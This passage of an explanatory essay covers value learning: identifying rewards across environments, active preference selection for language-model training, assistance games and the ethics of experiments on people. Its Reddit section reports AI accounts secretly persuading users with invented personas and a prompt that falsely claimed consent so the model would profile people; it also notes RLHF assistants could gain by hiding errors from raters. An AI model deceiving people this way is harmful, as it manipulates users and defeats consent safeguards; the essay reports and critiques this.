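The equation x + 0.9f = 2 has infinitely many solutions, including x = 2 and f = 0 for the woman who enjoys walks, and x = −7 and f = 10 for the woman who hates them. Suppose the assistant could also observe someone with the same rewards but a discount rate of 0.5. If this second person also walks on 88% of days, then x + 0.5f = 2, so f = 0. If she walks on only 12%, then x + 0.5f = −2. Subtracting this from x + 0.9f = 2 gives 0.4f = 4, so f = 10 and x = −7.

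The pill serves the same purpose without a second person. It makes her fit whatever she does, so her log odds of walking become x.

Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if, for any functions w and w̃, the equations

w(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ τ̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if at least one of the functions is constant. The marks distinguish the second environment's discount rate and probabilities from the first's. If the condition holds, the two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant. The learner recovers the scale as well, because Cao and colleagues assume that it knows how noisy the person is.

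They tried this in a simulation with ten states and five actions. Given one policy, for a discount rate of 0.95, an algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but were wrong. When it also had the best policy for a rate of 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with small numerical errors, from each of six random starting points.

In practice, the two situations also have to differ enough that a small error doesn't badly distort the estimate of f. If the assistant's figure for how often the second woman walks is off by 1 percentage point, its estimate of f is off by about 0.24 when the discount rates are 0.9 and 0.5. With rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error makes the estimate wrong by about 9.5, nearly the whole difference between the two walkers. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be numerically stable as well as solvable.

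### Checking whether the situations differ enough

Their condition is hard to check as it stands. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let P¹ₐ and P²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For every action, write the block

[ I − γ₁P¹ₐ   I − γ₂P²ₐ ]

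and stack the blocks on top of one another. With n states, two noisy experts determine the rewards up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. With three experts, a similar matrix must have rank 3n − 1.

The walkers have two states, fit and unfit, so the rank has to be 3. The pill achieves this, but a vitamin might not. Suppose walking makes a woman fit with probability 80% and resting with probability 30%, and the vitamin raises these figures to 90% and 40%. Walking still adds 50 percentage points, so the rank is only 2. She has the same reason to walk as before, so the assistant would learn nothing about her values by giving her the vitamin.

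Environments that differ at random usually meet the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues found that it held in all 100 of their simulations with 18 states and five actions. But everyday life includes things that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather, and they prove that the rewards then can't be identified from any number of experts. A woman who loves sunshine and one who is indifferent to it may make the same choices in every climate, because neither can affect how sunny it is.

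This ambiguity is often harmless, and Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when it is. Rewards learned in two environments are certain to produce the best policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the rewards. In a simulated windy grid, a learner that watched four experts, each in a different wind, could act optimally in any other wind, though it never identified the rewards. But an assistant advising the woman on whether to move to a sunnier city would need to know how much she values sunshine, because she would then be choosing how much of it she gets.

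Assumptions about the form of the rewards can resolve the remaining ambiguity. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799 because the firm can't control shocks to its productivity. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, existing capital and new investment, two environments determined the weights exactly.

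### Choosing the next situation

Later work looks for informative environments in larger problems. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a learner that finds, for each possible environment, the policy with the smallest expected loss given its current beliefs about the rewards. The person is then asked to act in the environment where this smallest expected loss is largest. This avoids spending the person's time on rewards that would never affect what the learner should do, and on mazes that nobody can solve, where every policy does equally badly.

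In one test, a simulated expert had to reach any of three goal squares while avoiding lava. If the maze never changed, it always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never detected the others. Three mazes designed by this method, with two demonstrations in each, revealed all three goals and the lava. Random mazes didn't, and some had no route to a goal.

In harder tasks, such as controlling simulated bodies, randomly varied situations did better. Each method in the table learned rewards from 50 demonstrations, then used them in ten environments that the demonstrations did not cover. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random behaviour.

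| Task | One environment | Random environments | Designed environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Designed environments beat a single environment in all four tasks, but they beat random environments in only two. The Swimmer result is uncertain, with a standard error of 12 for the designed environments. Careful design seems to matter most when an ordinary environment is unlikely to reveal something important, such as a distant goal.

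The learner can also choose what kind of feedback to collect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one shows that an action is better than all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between courses of events narrowed them most, but a single environment still left some ambiguity. The paper's algorithm therefore picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks feedback within each that is informative and takes little effort to give. This produced better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same budget evenly. However, the algorithm acts as a teacher who already knows the rewards, so the results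 show how few examples could be enough but not how a learner would find them.

Sometimes the learner doesn't know how the environment works either. If a guide recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure, she may prefer carrots, or the treasure may be almost impossible to reach. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner explore the paths itself while asking for her recommendations. With S states, A actions, H steps per attempt and rewards of up to R, their method needs at most about

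H⁵R²SA/ε²

observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the resulting loss below ε. In a simulation with four paths, it needed about 10,800 observations, compared with 17,800 for random exploration, though it made little difference in three simpler environments. This kind of exploration teaches the learner about the world but doesn't put the guide in a new situation. Even when it is complete, the learner has only the set of reward functions that fit her advice in that one environment.

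### Changing one's own behaviour

A learner that interacts with someone is part of her environment, so it can run experiments by changing its own behavior. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader, such as a ranger, who commits to a strategy and a follower, such as a poacher, who responds to it.

Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park on half of all days, and the poacher, who knows this, goes north 88% of the time instead of staying at home. If choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, going north must be worth 2 more to him on average. Perhaps the animals are worth 4 and meeting the patrol lowers his reward by 4, or perhaps the animals are worth 2 and he doesn't fear the patrol. Any fixed patrol rate, however long it continues, gives only one equation for these two unknowns. If the ranger instead patrols on 90% of days, a poacher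 who fears the patrol will go north only 60% of the time, while one who doesn't will still go 88%.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed strategy reveals enough for the leader to act well, even with infinitely many observations. Their method chooses strategies that should be informative about the follower's rewards. If those rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, then after K interactions the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that in some games no method can guarantee a loss below the order of √(d/K). Both bounds shrink at the same rate as K grows, but they differ by a factor of √d, so it remains open whether a better method could handle many features with fewer interactions.

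Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many interactions, whereas Amin and Singh's learner can halve its error with one more experiment. The difference arises because a learner can rely on a single answer from a perfect chooser but has to estimate a noisy chooser's probabilities from repeated choices.

### If the person doesn't plan as assumed

All of these guarantees assume that the learner knows how the person turns her rewards into choices, and that she does so almost rationally. If this is wrong, even good experiments can lead to false conclusions. Suppose the woman in the four places is wary of gambles and treats a chance q of the café as if it were q². She will leave the park only when q² exceeds 0.7, or when q exceeds 0.84. The algorithm will then estimate the park's reward as 0.84 instead of 0.7 and the library's as 0.55 instead of 0.3. More rounds would make these estimates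 more precise without correcting the error.

Different gambles could expose this mistake. From its figures, the learner would expect her to swap the park for a gamble between the café and the library once the chance of the café passed 64%, but she would actually swap only once it passed 76%. Still, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's chess player, no choice of environments could rule out that she wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

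Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not follow their model. They show that their results still hold for a broader family of noisy choosers, in which something other than the usual bonus keeps choices varied. However, the learner has to know which kind of noisy chooser it is observing.

### Variety that nobody planned

Mathematically, the learner doesn't need to create the different environments. Rolland and colleagues point out that one person who adapts as their surroundings change can supply the same information as several experts. They expect this to be useful in economics, where conditions are always changing.

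The walking diary could therefore contain the experiment the assistant wants to run. Suppose the woman cycled to work for some months, which kept her fit whether or not she walked. Cycling had the same effect as the pill would have had, so if she almost stopped walking during those months, she had been walking to be fit. The assistant can learn this without intervening, as long as it knows that she was cycling and how cycling affected her fitness.

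Her rewards must also have stayed the same, which an experimenter can make more likely by choosing the timing at random. If she cycled only in winter, the cold might explain why she stopped walking. A woman who gets 2 from a summer walk but loses 9 to the cold in winter gets −7 from a winter walk, the same as the woman who hates walks all year. To tell them apart, the assistant would need records of a summer when she cycled or a winter when she didn't.

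## Asking and experimenting with people in practice

Real systems have more modest options than Amin and Singh's learner. They can ask people to compare two things, ask what someone meant, vary what they show, or start helping while still unsure what the person wants.

### Choosing which comparison to ask about

Suppose an assistant knows that a woman walks on 88% of days, and thinks it equally likely that she enjoys walks or that she hates them but wants to be fit. It could ask what she would choose in an imagined situation. If she answers as noisily as she acts, with β = 1, the two explanations predict these answers:

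| Question | Chance of the first answer if she enjoys walks | Chance if she hates walks but wants to be fit | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your usual walk, or a rest? | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Tea or coffee? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| If a pill kept you fit anyway, a walk or a rest? | 88% | 0.1% | 0.19 |
| A walk twice as long, or a rest? | 98% | 0.7% | 0.24 |

The last column measures how much the explanations disagree. With two equally likely explanations, it is the square of half the difference between their predictions, so it can't exceed 0.25. The assistant should ask about the longer walk. The probability that the woman enjoys walks rises from 50% to 99% if she picks the longer walk, and falls to 2% if she would rather rest. The assistant can't predict at all whether she will choose tea or coffee, but it would learn nothing about walks from her answer.

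This rule can fail when the list of explanations leaves out the true one. If she loves walking for an hour but gets sore feet after that, she will choose to rest, and the assistant will wrongly conclude that she hates walking.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to train language models. For each prompt, the system writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which of any two a rater would prefer. The system then asks a rater about the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule favoured comparing "positive" with "neutral" over "positive" with "positive sentiment".

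This method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard one that used 200,000. At a minute per comparison, that would save raters about 3,000 hours. Part of the saving came from updating the model as comparisons came in, so later comparisons involved better answers, whereas the standard method collected every comparison before training began.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from comparing active selection with random selection, with models updated throughout in both conditions. Active selection made almost no difference to how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did stop one small model from losing much of its general ability in some runs. The paper tested only one selection rule, which differs from the one above, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

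The best rule also depends on what the comparisons are for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used several rules to collect comparisons, then trained a chatbot and a reward model on each set. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Pairs the rule selects | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.046 | +0.278 |
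| Pairs whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Pairs of answers that both seem likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Pairs that could plausibly differ most in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large differences did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match their performance with a full set collected without active selection. Selection therefore reduced the data needed much less for reward models, which are supposed to represent people's preferences.

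*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) recommends asking about near-ties instead. Suppose a learner has established that one answer beats another by between 1 and 5 units, and that a third differs from a fourth by between −0.5 and 0.5. The first range is wider, but it already shows which answer is better. If the goal is only to predict every preference correctly, the learner should ask about the second pair. If the goal is to measure how strongly people feel, the wider range matters more.

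Raters also have to concentrate hardest on near-ties. Asghari, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues all used AI models as judges, so their results don't show how a human rater would cope with thousands of deliberately difficult comparisons.

### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Developers use comparisons mainly to learn what people in general prefer. An assistant can also ask a *clarifying question* about what one person wants now. Whether it should ask depends on what it would do with the answer.

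In the umbrella example, the woman loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and either 4 or 40 by getting wet. Suppose the chance of rain is 5% and the assistant considers both figures equally likely. If she takes the umbrella, she loses 1. If she leaves it, her expected loss is either 0.2 or 2, which averages 1.1, so without asking, the assistant should recommend taking it. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can recommend leaving the umbrella if the figure is 4 and taking it if the figure is 40, for an average loss of 0.6.

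The question is therefore worth 0.4, and the assistant should ask only if the interruption does her less harm than that. If the chance of rain were 50%, she should take the umbrella in either case, so the question would be worth nothing.

The wording of the question matters too. Both women might say that they "really hate getting wet", so the assistant would learn more by asking, "Would you carry an umbrella for a 5% chance of rain?" As long as each woman accepts the 5%, this also separates her dislike of rain from her own forecast. Her answer doesn't show what she would do if her papers could get wet as well.

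### Varying what people see

People's answers to questions may differ from what they do. A system can learn about their actual choices by randomly varying what it shows them.

| What the system varies | What this can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts a rater judges | Whether experts' preferences differ from other people's, or experts just ask different questions | Whether non-experts can judge answers to questions they would never ask |
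| One feature of an answer, such as its length | How much that feature matters when it usually comes with others | The effects of features that nobody varied or that can't change alone |
| Which product a visitor sees | How the product affects clicks | Whether visitors are glad they clicked |

In the earlier drug-interaction example, using random prompts, we would find that 27% of people prefer the more technical answer, not the misleading 83% in the logs. But if most raters can't tell whether the answer is correct, the 27% may reflect style more than what patients need.

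Such experiments have a downside. The shop that sells tents and novels could show tents to 5,000 randomly chosen visitors and novels to another 5,000. It could expect click rates of about 21% for tents and 25% for novels, a difference of nearly five times the standard error. But it would get about 200 fewer clicks than if it showed novels to all 10,000 visitors.

### Helping while still uncertain

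An *assistance game* is a formal model of a person and an assistant who share the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant starts with a range of possible reward functions and learns from what the person does. It should ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption, and otherwise help without asking.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that, unlike in RLHF, the assistant's success depends on what the person actually values rather than on her feedback, so it has no reason to deceive her. In the example with the two installations, it would gain nothing by hiding an error message from the rater.

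The assistant's own actions create new evidence. If it books a swimming lesson for a woman who has never swum and she cancels, it learns something that her past behaviour couldn't have shown. But it still has to interpret the cancellation, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what it should conclude depends on her entire policy as well as on the action it saw.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that she would like a lesson, offers to book one, and she declines. If she declines only offers she doesn't want, the assistant can conclude that she doesn't want the lesson. If she also declines half the offers she would like, because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, there is still a one-in-three chance that she wants it. She may also act partly to influence what the assistant believes. If she exaggerates her reluctance so that it stops asking, an assistant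 that doesn't realise this will overestimate how much she dislikes swimming.

An assistance game therefore still requires knowing the person's planner. The assistant in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has to infer both her tastes and her errors, but the game assumes that both players know in advance how likely different tastes and errors are. Without some such assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too.

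*AssistanceZero* also gives two practical reasons why few developers use assistance games. Planning under uncertainty about the reward function is computationally very hard, and training requires an accurate model of how people respond to the assistant. The paper tests its approach in Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a structure without knowing the plan. A structure is a much clearer goal than most things people want from an assistant.

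### Which experiment to pay for

When an experiment is expensive, it helps to know beforehand how much it could reveal. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) presents a method for questions that existing data can answer only with a range. For each possible experiment, the method calculates the widest range that any result could leave. An experiment's *potency* is the amount by which it is guaranteed to narrow the original range. The method is meant to find the set of experiments with the greatest potency that fits the budget.

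Their numerical example can describe the banking app. Suppose users decide for themselves whether to look at a recommendation. In the logs, 20% look and open an account, 10% look and don't open one, 30% open one without looking, and 40% do neither. The share who would open an account only if they looked at the recommendation could be anything from 0% to 60%.

| Experiment | Cost | Widest range that could remain |
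|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 points |
| Show the recommendation to a random group | 1 | 50 points |
| Hide it from a random group | 1 | 50 points |
| Both | 2 | 40 points |

If 90% of the users who had to see the recommendation opened an account, the range would shrink to between 40% and 60%. But the bank can't count on that result when it decides what to pay for.

Maringgele and Etesami also apply the method to survey data on exercise and diabetes from 5,833 Americans. Under their assumptions about what affects what, the data show only that exercise changes the probability of avoiding diabetes by between −0.445 and +0.419.

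| What researchers would find out | Cost | Guaranteed reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| A: how many people would get diabetes only if they exercised | 1 | 0.44 |
| B: how many people would have diabetes if nobody exercised | 2 | 0.36 |
| C: how many people would have diabetes if everyone exercised | 2 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.78 |

C is the best choice with a budget of 2, but A and B together are the best choice with a budget of 3. Buying the most informative experiment first can therefore waste money. Finding the best set is hard in general, but Maringgele and Etesami's quick checks rule out, on average, between 50% and 88% of single experiments before the slow calculations begin.

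A is a counterfactual, so researchers can't learn it from an ordinary trial. The method lets them enter an assumption in place of an experiment and assign it a cost, but the cost doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. For example, if they assume that exercise never causes diabetes, the effect must lie between 0.074 and 0.419. The method also requires a correct diagram of what affects what.

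A value learner could use the cost to represent the burden on the people involved. But someone would have to decide how much a tedious questionnaire or an upsetting question burdens those people, and that depends on their values.

### When asking changes the answer

These methods mostly assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reason to doubt this in 1971. They showed students pairs of bets such as these:

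- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many students chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. One explanation is that people think mainly about the chance of winning when they choose and about the size of the prize when they name a price. They seem to form a preference when asked, and to form different ones for different questions.

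A system that learned from these students' choices would therefore infer a different reward function than a system that learned from their prices. Asking more questions of each kind would make both systems more confident but would not bring their reward functions closer together.

Irrelevant numbers can also affect answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) first asked people whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. People with the highest digits then offered about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest offered about $16. Yet both groups generally offered more for better products, so a system that checked their answers for consistency would not have detected the bias. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

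The wording of a question also affects people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. If a system randomly used each wording half the time, it would find that 47% favoured the programme. It could measure the effect of the wording very precisely, but it would not learn which answer people would stand by.

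Active learning may make such problems harder to detect, because earlier answers determine later questions. If an assistant first asks someone about a two-hour walk, a one-hour walk may then seem short. The assistant can reduce this risk by varying the order and wording of its questions and by comparing people's answers with what they do. If the answers agree, it has good reason to rely on them. Some preferences, such as wanting to keep scorpions out of the bedroom, are unlikely to depend on the wording.

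### Experimenting before a system is safe

The 2016 post about Utopamine raised a safety problem for all these methods. They let a system act on people before it has learned what those people value, but the system would already need to know something about their values to tell which experiments would harm them.

Designers already know enough about people's preferences to rule out the most harmful experiments, and models trained on text can help, so this is less of a vicious circle than it seems. Cases where people differ are harder. For example, a question about childhood might be trivial for one person and distressing for another.

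A system that can only talk may also have considerable power. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

Influence during ordinary use may be much weaker. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. A few clarifying questions are therefore unlikely to change someone's politics much, but an untrusted system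 could do harm if it were free to use such questions to argue for a view.

Possible precautions include having people run the experiments, asking participants for consent, keeping the stakes low and limiting what the system may do. An experiment on Reddit shows how each can fail.

### The Reddit experiment

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with almost 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone.

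According to the researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), they randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. One kind used only the post. Another also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
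|---|---|---|
| AI, using the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, using personal details as well | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 3% | 2–3% |

The difference between the AI replies and ordinary users' replies is large, but the researchers didn't randomise that comparison. For example, the AI system skipped posts that required recent knowledge. It also usually replied within minutes, although the researchers say their results hold after accounting for timing. Profiling people made no clear difference. The researchers also left out 583 posts that had since been deleted, which could bias even the randomised comparisons if some kinds of reply led to more deletions.

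A researcher reviewed every comment in this experiment before it appeared. Yet Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some comments came from accounts that claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewers have the same blind spots as the system or want the experiment to go ahead. It would be weaker still if a system proposed thousands of experiments a day.

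*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes a prompt that barred the model from lying about facts but allowed it to invent a persona, so the rule did not prevent some of the most objectionable lies. Another prompt, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that users had given informed consent, so a model that would refuse to profile people without their consent couldn't have protected them.

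The researchers said asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, because people would have known they might be talking to AI. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when a study may go ahead without consent. It must carry no more risk than daily life, it must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. A study in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community. The Reddit researchers told the moderators only afterwards. Hurst also thinks the trauma counsellor alone would probably have put the study outside the low-risk category.

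The researchers had a reasonable scientific argument for using a real forum, since people may behave differently in a paid survey. Kalla's results support the general point that the setting matters. But Kalla studied hidden persuasion over eight weeks by giving participants a chatbot rather than sending fake members into a community.

The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal, but Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, said the experiment had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. This harm affects everyone who uses the forum, so consent from the people who received AI replies would not have been enough to justify it.

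Outside review was weak as well. The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Search Engine Journal quotes the moderators' complaint that the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says it wasn't responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish.

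Passive data were available, and Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models' persuasiveness. Nobody had to receive an AI reply without knowing it, but researchers can't tell from the archive whether an AI reply would have changed the mind of the person who wrote a post. Passive research can also raise ethical problems. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors retracted it after the community they had studied complained.

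### Consent, burden and smaller experiments

Consent would have prevented much of the harm on Reddit, but it limits what researchers can learn. Suppose half of an app's users agree to an experiment, and 70% of them turn out to want daily reminders. If researchers know nothing about the other half, the share of all users who want reminders could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. People who know they are in an experiment may also change their behaviour. And if an experiment could change someone's values, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories, that person can consent only based on their current values.

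Keeping the stakes low also limits what a system can learn. An assistant can find out which documentaries a woman likes by trial and error, but it can't learn this way whether she would want a risky operation. Small burdens also add up. If a company asks ten million users a question that takes five seconds to answer, it uses almost 14,000 hours of their time. Active selection can reduce this burden if its savings carry over to real people.

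For many everyday questions, the person could run the experiment herself. The woman with the walking diary could toss a coin each morning for two months and go for a walk on heads. The assistant would suggest the experiment and analyse the results, while she decided whether to take part and when to stop. About thirty days with a walk and thirty without would usually be enough to tell whether walks or free time explain her good days. Her ratings could be affected by her expectations, since she would know which days included a walk. She would also have to trust the assistant not to suggest something harmful, but she could judge this experiment for herself because at worst she would take a walk she didn't want.
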